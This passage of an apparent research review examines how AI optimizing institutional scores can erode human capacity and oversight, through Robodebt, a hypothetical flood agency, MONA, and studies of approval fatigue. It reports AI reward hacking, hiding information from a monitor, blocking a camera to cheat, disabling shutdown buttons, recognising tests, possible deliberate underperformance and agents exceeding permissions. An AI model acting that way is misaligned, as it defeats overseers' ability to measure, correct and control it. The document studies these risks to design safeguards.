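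The biggest difficulty is still that the outcome variable measures publicity, because an incident enters the database only if somebody reports it publicly. The figures therefore fit good administration just as well as they fit the Chancellor Trap. Niu presents the analysis only as a plausibility check.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for overpaid welfare recipients, shows what can happen when a government removes people from a decision. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, the scheme calculated that income solely from a yearly average.

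Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and honestly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The yearly total of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system would flag this person as having earned and concealed 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefits. An official reviewing the file could have asked when the job ended.

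At its peak in 2017, the scheme sent 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts, according to *Robodebt*, a summary by the Australian Greens, a political party. The government claimed a total of 1.7 billion dollars from 453,000 people. It had expected to save 1.5 billion dollars but ended up with a net cost of 565 million, according to the official inquiry, as cited by the Greens. Anyone who judged the scheme by notices sent or debts claimed would still have called it a success.

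That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, covered the harm to recipients, the effects on staff who had to run the scheme, and the cost of settling a class action and cancelling debts based on averaging. The commissioner called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the finding that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

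The scheme also made its own mistakes hard to correct. It shifted the burden of proof from the welfare agency to recipients, who now had to show that they did not owe money. Niu argues that the system made it practically impossible for poor people to challenge a notice and kept ministers from seeing the harm, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. Nobody can test that last claim, but officials working by hand would at least have sent the wrong notices more slowly.

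Robodebt applied a simple averaging rule, which people chose and kept using after it had begun to do harm. It involved no AI that learned or pursued a goal, and a capable AI that knew the law might even have objected to the rule. The case therefore provides little evidence about lost skills or powerful optimizers. But noticing and correcting mistakes is part of competence, and Robodebt shows that a government can become worse at this while sending out thousands of decisions a week.

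### Why governments need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry about substitution to whole states. People influence their government deliberately, by voting and protesting. They also influence it without trying, because it can't function without them. It needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight, officials to carry out its decisions and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. This need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse an order.

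If AI systems come to produce most of the wealth, do most of the paperwork and run most of the policing, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their people and can buy the loyalty of important groups. The change could happen without any government planning it, since each one might hand over a little more work to AI to keep up with its rivals or cut costs.

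In the meantime, Kulveit and colleagues think daily life in such a state might improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services. Most published indicators of government capacity would then rise. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the worst case, the state would eventually pursue its own survival with no regard for its citizens.

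How convincing this is depends on how much governments respond to citizens because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and still answers to its citizens, probably because the country had strong democratic institutions before it found any. These cases suggest that votes and institutions can keep governments responsive even when they have less need of their citizens. But pensioners' votes count because judges, police officers and civil servants accept the results of elections, and AI might take over their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and incentives and don't measure the effect.

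The flood agency is a small-scale example of the same logic. It used to rely on residents to report leaks and fill sandbags, so it held public meetings and answered their letters. With sensors and automatic pumps, it could stop holding the meetings without increasing its response time.

### Helping one person at another's expense

In the grid-world experiments by Yang and colleagues, an assistant that helped one person often took power from a bystander. How often depended heavily on what the assistant was trained to do. Yang and colleagues measure a person's empowerment by how much that person's next three actions reveal about the state of the world that follows. If the world ends up the same whatever the person does, the value is zero. The harm to a bystander is then

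$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment added up over a whole episode, with later steps counting for less. The reference assistant acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

A simulated user and a bystander walked towards their own goals on a grid of five squares by five, while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 for each row:

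| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

On the same layouts, the most capable assistants behaved very differently depending on their objective. The assistant that served the user's goal kept freezing the bystander whenever the two people were close, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with the goal it had inferred. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. Some harm came from inaction. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user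 never needed to go to that corner.

Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the two people's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals under the new objective.

The experiments involve only one user and one simulated bystander, which is far from a society, and the bystander can't complain, vote or hire a lawyer. In a real city, almost everyone would use some AI systems and be a bystander to others. The losses might cancel out or fall on the same people every time, and the experiments can't show which. They do give the flood agency's directors a reason to ask whom the dispatch AI serves. If it serves headquarters, it might treat a district head who wants a gate open for irrigation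 as an obstacle.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this bias by having their AI value the power of everyone affected. They suspect that it might still gain more power than it gives people. For example, it might do research and honestly report everything it finds, but if only the AI can understand some of the results, only the AI can use them directly. They note that it is debatable whether this is a problem when people gain power too.

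Another of their results bears more directly on substitution. In a toy model, a person has power $y$ with the AI's help and a smaller amount $x$ without it, and the AI can disable a pause button and a destroy button. Under most settings it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless certain quantities, including $y-x$, are too large. $y-x$ is also the loss that a withdrawal test would reveal. The more a person depends on the AI, the more reason it has to prevent a pause, including a pause for a test.

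The objective doesn't by itself discourage such dependence, because it counts what people can achieve with the AI's help as their own power. Heitzig and Potham suggest, but have not yet tested, making the AI assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random or even against people's power. The AI would then have a reason to leave people able to cope without it.

### Isn't this true of every tool?

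On one view, the flood agency's AI is as much a part of the agency as its pumps. If the AI sends out crews in 18 minutes instead of 60, fewer people drown, and the agency has become more competent. A modern city likewise depends on electricity and stops working within hours without it, but few people would call it less competent than a medieval town. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables, and they are better off with the tools that replaced those skills.

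Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts much of this. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone has set the goal, and agrees that many skills could then disappear without much loss. Specialization already means that nobody understands everything they depend on. But Yao worries that an institution may keep producing good results after people can no longer explain, challenge or repair them. For example, a public agency might send an applicant a correct decision when nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule is the way it is.

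The comparison with electricity does show that a withdrawal test can't settle the matter alone, since almost every modern institution would fail one if it lost its power supply. Whether an AI makes a society more competent or substitutes for its competence depends on whether people can redirect the AI, contest what it does, and manage without it.

Redirecting the dispatch AI means changing its purpose. Suppose the valley's residents decide to let the lower fields flood so that the town stays dry. Unlike a pump, the AI chooses which district to protect every time it ranks the gates, so the directors need to be able to change that ranking and check that the change has worked. If their only check is to ask the AI whether its priorities have changed, they have limited control over those priorities.

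A farmer whose field floods should be able to find out why the fourth gate shut late and appeal to someone who understands the reason and can order a correction. Robodebt failed on this point because recipients had to disprove their debts without being told in the notices how they were calculated. Not every farmer has to understand the software, but a right of appeal is worth little if the officials who hear it simply ask the same AI.

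People can manage without the AI even if they don't perform as well as it does. If water from the upper valley takes two hours to reach the town, officers who need 90 minutes without the AI can still protect the town. By that standard, the agency in the table passes in the third year and fails in the sixth, although its official response time improved in between. Dependence on electricity is tolerable partly because hospitals keep generators and many engineers know how to repair the grid. An agency could likewise keep a few trained dispatchers or a second AI system from another supplier.

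If the answer to all three questions is yes, the objection succeeds, and a society with good AI services really is more competent. Otherwise, people may still have excellent services, but they have lost some of their ability to decide, act or correct mistakes. Keeping that ability requires practice, which takes up working hours and can slow responses, since an officer who handles a minor flood by hand for training will act more slowly than the AI would have. Yao also warns against keeping people involved for its own sake, because human officials can be biased, tired or corrupt.

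### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. In these accounts, each change makes the next more likely, and almost nothing resists it. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the loom-breakers were.

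Countries also have different laws and institutions. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička doubts they would all lose control in the same way at the same time. If one valley kept its human dispatchers and its neighbour didn't, people could compare the two after a storm.

This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it offers less protection against substitution. The loom-breakers could see that they were losing their livelihoods, but Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Robodebt did obvious harm to hundreds of thousands of people, but the Royal Commission didn't deliver its final report until six years after the notices peaked. Residents of the flood valley would have no such grievance, because the crews would keep arriving sooner. Jedlička also cautions that societies'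 past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee that they will escape another, especially one involving AI that is cleverer than they are.

The duty officers are most likely to notice the decline early, since they can feel their own skills fading. The directors could ask them about it in the third year, but by the sixth, nobody at the dispatch desk remembers doing the job by hand.

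## Can rules on measurement and conduct tie the score to real capacity?

The flood agency's directors could have caught the decline at the dispatch desk in the second year by cutting off the AI for a day and timing the officers. A rule requiring such a day is a process constraint, meaning that it governs how the AI may raise the score, whatever the score turns out to be. Some process constraints protect the measurement from the AI's influence, while others limit the AI's conduct, for example by barring it from giving orders. Nobody has reported testing either kind on an AI told to make an institution more competent. The evidence comes from small training experiments, teams of software agents and tests of current models, and several of the rules are only proposals.

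### Keeping the measurement out of the AI's reach

The agency's AI schedules the drills, drafts the plans and writes to the district heads who answer the survey, so it can influence its own score. The directors could give all the measuring to an auditor who chooses the drill dates and records how quickly the crews respond. The auditor would need a separate budget to resist pressure from the agency, since World Bank staff changed Doing Business data under pressure from their superiors. The auditor could also ask residents of flooded streets, who have less reason than officials to flatter the agency, whether the last warning reached them before the flood.

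An independent tester isn't enough if the test is easy to recognise. Issues in Science and Technology describes how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Surprise drills reduce this risk, because an AI that doesn't know the date can't move the crews to the gates the night before.

The directors could also keep an indicator secret. Suppose the auditor measures how long it takes to turn each gate's wheel by hand and never tells the AI. If the readiness score rises from 60 to 95 while the wheels get stiffer, something is wrong with the score. But a secret indicator becomes less reliable as the directors use it. If they try ten versions of the AI and keep the one with the best secret result, they are selecting on that indicator too, and every correction they give the AI reveals a little of what they saw. The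 indicator stays reliable longer if they use it only as an alarm.

Issues in Science and Technology recommends using several measures that constrain each other, evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses that cancel a measure unless somebody shows that it still works. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best performers, and gains without better real-world results. The directors should therefore have become suspicious when all ten districts had filed every plan.

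### A withdrawal test for the flood agency

On a randomly chosen day, the auditor disconnects the AI from the dispatch desk and gives the duty officer a forecast and a list of jammed gates. Staff may use anything that would still work with the power and data lines down, including printed checklists that the AI wrote earlier. The AI keeps monitoring the real river and takes over if the water passes a set level.

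Suppose the speed part of the readiness score is 100 for a response within 20 minutes and falls steadily to 0 at 120 minutes, when water from the upper valley reaches the town. In the third year, the agency might get these results:

| Part of the score | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 100 (all ten on file) | 40 (four crews can carry out their plan) |
| Speed | 100 (20 minutes) | 30 (90 minutes) |
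| Agreement | 100 (survey with names) | 50 (secret ballot after a month without messages from the AI) |
| Readiness score | 100 | 40 |

How often to test depends on how much luck affects a drill. Suppose weather and staffing make response times vary with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. With one test a year, luck alone would produce an apparent slowdown of 20 minutes or more from one year to the next about 17 percent of the time. Averaging four tests a year would cut that to about 3 percent. If each test takes a day for four dispatchers and ten crews of six, four tests use 256 working days, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year.

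A falling unaided score suggests that the agency is becoming less able to cope without the AI, but the drills may also have become harder. The auditor could check this by giving the same drills to a neighbouring valley that has no AI. If veterans still respond in 60 minutes and new officers need 120, the agency has stopped training people. If the veterans have slowed down too, they probably need practice. The neighbouring valley also helps the auditor estimate how capable the staff would be if the AI had never arrived, which the test alone can't show. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) uses this comparison to define value as what something adds to people's lasting capabilities, relative to what would have happened otherwise.

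The directors should judge the AI by the unaided score, not by the gap between the aided and unaided scores. In the third year, the gap in response times is 70 minutes. An AI told to shrink that gap could slow its own response from 20 minutes to 80, which would cut the gap to 10 minutes without teaching anyone anything.

### Limiting what the AI may do

Rules on conduct also have drawbacks. If the AI may recommend orders but not send them, the officers stay in practice, but each response takes fifteen minutes longer. Barring the AI from contacting the district heads keeps it from persuading them the evening before the survey, but also from asking them which pump fails in cold weather. The agency could have a separate system, whose reward doesn't depend on the survey, interview the district heads instead.

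Niu proposes four counter-measures to the Chancellor Trap, in which officials keep the right to decide but lose the practical ability to govern. One is a record of what the AI left out. Alongside each important document, the system would list the sources it used, the sources it found but rejected, and the passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each exclusion. If the flood agency's AI shortened an engineering report, the district heads could see that it had dropped the paragraph about the bridge that floods first. An auditor could also check hundreds of these lists for patterns, such as the repeated omission of objections from one district.

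Niu would also slow approval of high-stakes decisions. Before an order took effect, the official would have to request more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason for approving it. Niu expects few private companies to accept such delays while their competitors move faster, so the requirement would probably have to come from regulation or government purchasing rules.

Another counter-measure is to separate whoever raises the score from whoever judges whether the result is safe. Niu's example of the danger is a widely used American health algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. It therefore gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and this stayed largely hidden until outside researchers examined it. Niu wants the judge to be able to block a release and to prove its independence with a record of actual refusals.

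Finally, every recommendation would come with a case against it, and someone would have to record how they decided between the two. At the flood agency, a second AI could draft the hill plan whenever the first drafted the bridge plan. This would make disagreement routine, so an official wouldn't need unusual courage to object. If the same model writes both drafts, however, both may omit the same problems.

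Niu supports these measures with arguments and cases but doesn't test them. Each could become a new proxy. An AI could hide the bridge paragraph among 400 exclusions marked "redundant", and a judge who has to show refusals could block a few harmless projects every year just to meet that requirement. The records still help, because an auditor can pick some exclusions at random and read the originals, which nobody can do with unrecorded omissions.

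### Rewarding steps that people can judge beforehand

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high total reward. An agent trained this way may take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. The flood agency's AI might spend a year persuading people to hold drills on dry weekday mornings, then perfect the agency's response in those conditions.

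Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and propose a training method that removes the incentive for it. Ordinary training credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits action $a$ in situation $s$ only with

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still carry out a long project, but training gives it a reason to take only steps the overseer expects to help.

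In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it, and part of its reward depended on the code passing those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and it earned a high measured reward even though its code did badly on better tests that the experimenters had held back. Training with MONA used the same grading and produced a lower measured reward but better code.

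In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model performed much worse, while the MONA model's performance did not change.

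A third experiment used a grid world in which a camera ended the game once it detected a box falling into a hole. An agent could cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's data that the ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs and the MONA agent in none.

The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an approval score for the loan task that they computed by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and grading its decision, and the hidden hints about nationality came back. At the flood agency, engineers would therefore have to rate a training programme before any drill, and the AI would get no later credit for the drill times. The auditor would still measure those times so the directors could find out if the engineers' judgement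 was poor.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as filing a polished plan that no crew can carry out. The AI still gets its reward if the engineers like polished plans. MONA therefore works better against schemes that unfold over months than against hollow compliance. It also rules out good ideas that people can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. Partly because of this drawback, they don't recommend MONA for current systems.

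The overseer in the grid world judged perfectly, but no engineer can build one that does. Heath replaced it with an overseer that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that imperfect overseers are safe.

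### Making the AI plan for its own failure

Heitzig and Potham would have the AI allow for its own failure, to keep people from depending on it too much. In an appendix to their paper on human power, they add to the AI's model of the world a fixed chance, at every step, that the AI stops working and does nothing. This chance must be greater than the rate at which the AI discounts the future.

A simplified calculation shows why that threshold matters. Suppose the AI adds up people's ability over all future years, multiplying by $\gamma$ for each year of delay, and expects to fail permanently with probability $\delta$ each year. The share of the total weight that falls on what people can do after it has failed is

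$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

When $\delta$ equals the discount rate $1-\gamma$, this share is about one half. With a 2 percent discount rate and a 10 percent yearly chance of failure, it is 83 percent.

Suppose the AI can either run the dispatch desk itself, which gives the agency an ability of 10 while the AI works and 2 after it fails, or coach the officers, which gives 7 and 6. If the AI expects to work forever, it takes over the desk. With the assumed chance of failure, taking over is worth about 3.4 and coaching about 6.2, so it coaches. A realistic failure rate of one in a thousand would put only 5 percent of the weight on unaided ability, and the AI would take over again. The designers therefore have to make it plan for a higher failure rate than they expect.

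The appendix reverses the sign of the objective for the AI's later self in case the AI becomes corrupted. One weakness of planning for failure is that anything that outlasts the AI counts, including a second AI from another supplier. The flood agency would then survive the loss of one system, but its officers still couldn't dispatch a crew. The AI also estimates what people could do without it, so the directors would need withdrawal tests to check its estimates.

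### Which rules helped teams of AI agents?

An agency that divides its work among several AI agents could have them check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other organizational rules on teams of Claude models. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend at most 1,000 dollars per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible.

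The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent when both ran on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Across five models, the difference averaged 24 points, and it shrank to 4 when the analysis controlled for those three behaviours.

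Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat gave mixed results. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements raised it by 15 points, apparently by making each agent more cautious, since the agents did not test more. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and worked most reliably.

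The combination was also the most reliable in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, although one model's teams still scored 8 points below the single agent. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent in that task, at 3 points, so a good result on one task didn't predict the result on the next. All the agents were Claude models, and in these tasks the agents had to give up some savings or readership to gain safety.

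These results favour making someone responsible for the whole outcome over having each part approved separately. At the flood agency, ten correct district plans could still send every crew over the same bridge. The results also qualify Niu's case for separate judges, since reviewers who could only request changes achieved little, while the successful lead was a team member who could fix problems. If the agency bars its AI from making decisions, it should give the authority to decide to a human officer who also has time to test the whole response.

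### Rehearsed drills and suspected tests

If every withdrawal test uses the same jammed gate on a dry morning, the AI can coach the staff for that drill and nothing else. The auditor could instead pick three of the ten gates at random to jam, which gives 120 combinations, and more if the weather and time of day also vary. Coaching the staff on every combination would take longer than teaching them to do the job.

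Tests of the AI's conduct are harder to protect. To check that it obeys a ban on contacting the district heads, the directors might give it a tempting opportunity and watch. But the AI may recognise the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of its models detects tests more easily, for example by noticing made-up data or inconsistent responses from the tools they use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than the team expected.

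A model that suspects a test doesn't always behave better. Infobae also describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 percent of similar cases from real use. They did worse in the tests by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the size of this gap is uncertain because the test runs and real cases matched only roughly. The purpose they assigned to the test seems to have mattered most. They respected the warnings in 61 percent of runs when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 23 percent when they thought the aim was to see whether they would resist malicious instructions.

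More realistic tests help, but it is hard to know how much. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and that a model could deliberately do badly on one. The agency should block the AI's access to the heads' inboxes as well as forbidding it to write to them, because current agents sometimes work around restrictions that get in the way of a task, as UK AISI has seen in its own tests.

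A withdrawal test avoids part of this problem because people take it with the AI disconnected. The directors are more likely to be its weak point, since they have to publish a score of 40 next to a score of 100 and could raise the 40 by asking for easier drills. The auditor should therefore set the difficulty, and changing it should require the consent of someone whose reputation doesn't depend on the result.

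## Can human approval keep people in charge?

An auditor who times the duty officers every quarter can discover that the agency has lost ability, but only after the loss. Ratification, which requires people to approve a change before it takes effect, could prevent the loss. Before the flood agency's AI could move every pump to a depot beside the river, someone would have to read the proposal, understand it and approve it.

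### What people can approve

In the narrowest form of human approval, an official approves single actions, such as an order to shut the fourth gate at noon. A dispatcher who knows the valley can catch a wrong gate number or a crew sent down a closed road. However, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. If the AI asks to move one pump to the riverside depot on Monday and another on Tuesday, each request looks harmless, and the dispatcher can't tell from either one that all the pumps will be there by Friday.

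A legislature, or the voters in a referendum, can instead approve a standing policy. The regional parliament might let the AI shut gates without asking while the river is below a set level, and forbid it to flood inhabited land at any level. Parliament can also settle conflicts that no dispatcher should settle alone, such as whether the lower fields should flood to keep the town dry. But it can't catch a wrong order on a particular night, and it depends on the AI to apply the policy as intended. Human subordinates learn their manager's reasons through training and conversation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people have to state those reasons for an AI agent in advance, in a form that the agent can follow and people can later inspect. If the law explained that the fields may flood because nobody lives there, the AI would have some guidance on a night when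 people were camping there.

A citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence and deliberate, could approve the measure itself. Its members might ask why the readiness score counts plans on file but ignores rusted gates, or why it gives ten district heads' opinions as much weight as the speed of the response. They could catch an omission that would distort everything the AI does, which a dispatcher approving one order at a time would never see. But they are unlikely to think of everything the score leaves out, or to foresee how a strong optimizer would exploit the version they choose.

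### What approval adds

An AI that pursues a score has no reason to protect anything the score leaves out, but the people who approve its plans may know what is missing. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency that suggests such knowledge can improve results. Analysts were randomly assigned to receive their cases from a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggesting a completion date for each case, which didn't change the managers' role, raised it by about 4 points. The managers drew up the lists themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have contributed the same knowledge by accepting or rejecting a finished list.

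Approval also gives people ownership of a change. District heads who have voted for an evacuation plan have a reason to learn it, and residents know whom to blame if it fails. If an AI imposed an excellent plan, the valley's residents would get no better at making decisions together. But requiring approval may make the plan worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that human monitors increased the uptake of automated decision-making but made it less accurate. The agency might accept a slightly worse plan if the crews were more likely to follow it.

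### How often should an AI ask?

Heitzig and Potham work out how often an AI that values human power would ask for confirmation. A person wants either A or B and gives an order. The AI has committed itself to acting only after the order and $k-1$ confirmations, so the person answers $k$ times in all. Each answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. If the answers don't all agree, the process starts again. The person's capability to get the outcome they want is

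$$C(k)=\frac{\gamma_h^{k}(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^{k}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)},$$

where $\gamma_h$ discounts each step of delay. The top of the fraction covers a round in which every answer is right, and the bottom allows for repeated rounds after mixed answers. With a discount of 0.99 and an error rate of 10 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Answers required, $k$ | Chance of ending with the wrong outcome | Average number of steps | Capability |
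|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The best choice is $k=2$, one order and one confirmation. A second confirmation would remove most of the remaining errors, but these are so few that the added delay would do slightly more harm. The best $k$ depends on the error rate. At 1 percent, the AI should obey at once, and at 30 percent it should ask for two confirmations. At 50 percent, the answers carry no information, so the AI should obey at once.

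The calculation assumes that errors are independent slips, such as a tired officer pressing the wrong button. But an officer who falsely believes that the bridge is dry will order an evacuation over it and confirm the order every time. If officers are misled in one case out of ten and never slip, one order in ten is wrong whatever $k$ is, and confirmations only add delay. This matters because the same objective can reward an AI for giving people false beliefs.

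### Why people approve what they should refuse

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

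*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through 40 percent of these overreaching actions. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group let through about 60 percent.

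The standing rules did worse mainly because they settled so little in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and someone had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead. Some participants may have welcomed an action they hadn't requested, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. They were also managing emails and purchases, not a river. Still, a parliament could easily make the same choice by passing a law that lets the AI issue any important order "with the approval of the responsible officer", which would leave every hard case to the dispatch desk.

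*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects approval fatigue with two older findings about automation. One is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The other is anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. It is a position paper that draws on other people's experiments.

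*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* simulated a welfare office in which four language models, acting as reviewers, made 16,070 decisions about eligibility with recommendations from an algorithm. In routine cases, the share of the algorithm's errors they corrected was between 16.7 and 43.1 percentage points lower when they saw its recommendation before making a provisional assessment rather than after. The effect would need to be tested on human officials before it could be assumed to apply to them.

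Studies of people have had more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found no automation bias in experiments that included 1,345 civil servants. They took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which had probably made them more alert to such problems. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes several studies in which people often overrode the AI's recommendations, but also cites an assessment that the overall evidence is weak.

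In an online fact-checking experiment, people trusted the AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked participants to judge whether statements were true, sometimes after showing them the AI's estimate. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm to the quality of their own information. They lost more accuracy by giving their own judgement too much weight. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people.

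Unlike a duty officer, the fact-checkers didn't have to please a boss or answer for a flood. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that government decision-makers may put in too little effort when outcomes don't reveal how hard they worked, and may worry too much about conspicuous mistakes. For example, a judge gets more blame for releasing a defendant who reoffends than for detaining someone unnecessarily. Fear of similar blame can keep a duty officer from overruling the AI. Time pressure adds to this, and Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that systems bought to save time can make officials more likely to defer to them.

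People may work less hard when an AI judges their work, depending on how much they care about it. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that addresses food insecurity, and varied whether a person or an AI evaluated them. Evaluation by AI reduced effort by 11 to 14 percent among volunteers with little commitment to the cause, and had no effect on the strongly committed. Performance pay did not fix the problem. Another online experiment, *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), found that people produced more work, but of lower quality, when they knew an AI would judge it. Both experiments studied people whose work an AI would judge, so the results apply more directly to the staff whose drills and plans the AI assesses than to a duty officer, who grades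 the AI's work.

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) presents a formal model of academic peer review, a situation closer to the officer's. In the model, as AI gets better at writing reviews, some people who would once have declined to review a paper now agree and leave the work to the AI. The editor finds it easier to recruit reviewers, but their average effort falls. An agency that measured oversight by counting its approving officers could miss a similar drop in effort.

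### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the flood agency's AI makes 120 proposals a day, of which six are bad. A proper check takes 12 minutes, because the officer has to look at a map and phone the crew. An officer who reviews for six hours a day can check 30 proposals. Checking all 120 would take 24 hours, so the agency would need four officers who do nothing else.

If the agency has only one officer, sending every proposal to that officer may be less safe than sending some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of checks. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further check until it reaches 20 percent. The table applies this model to an officer with a capacity of 30, using invented figures for how well the agency sorts the proposals by risk:

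| Proposals the officer reviews | Bad ones among them | Average reliability | Bad ones caught, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 6 | 53% | 3.2 |
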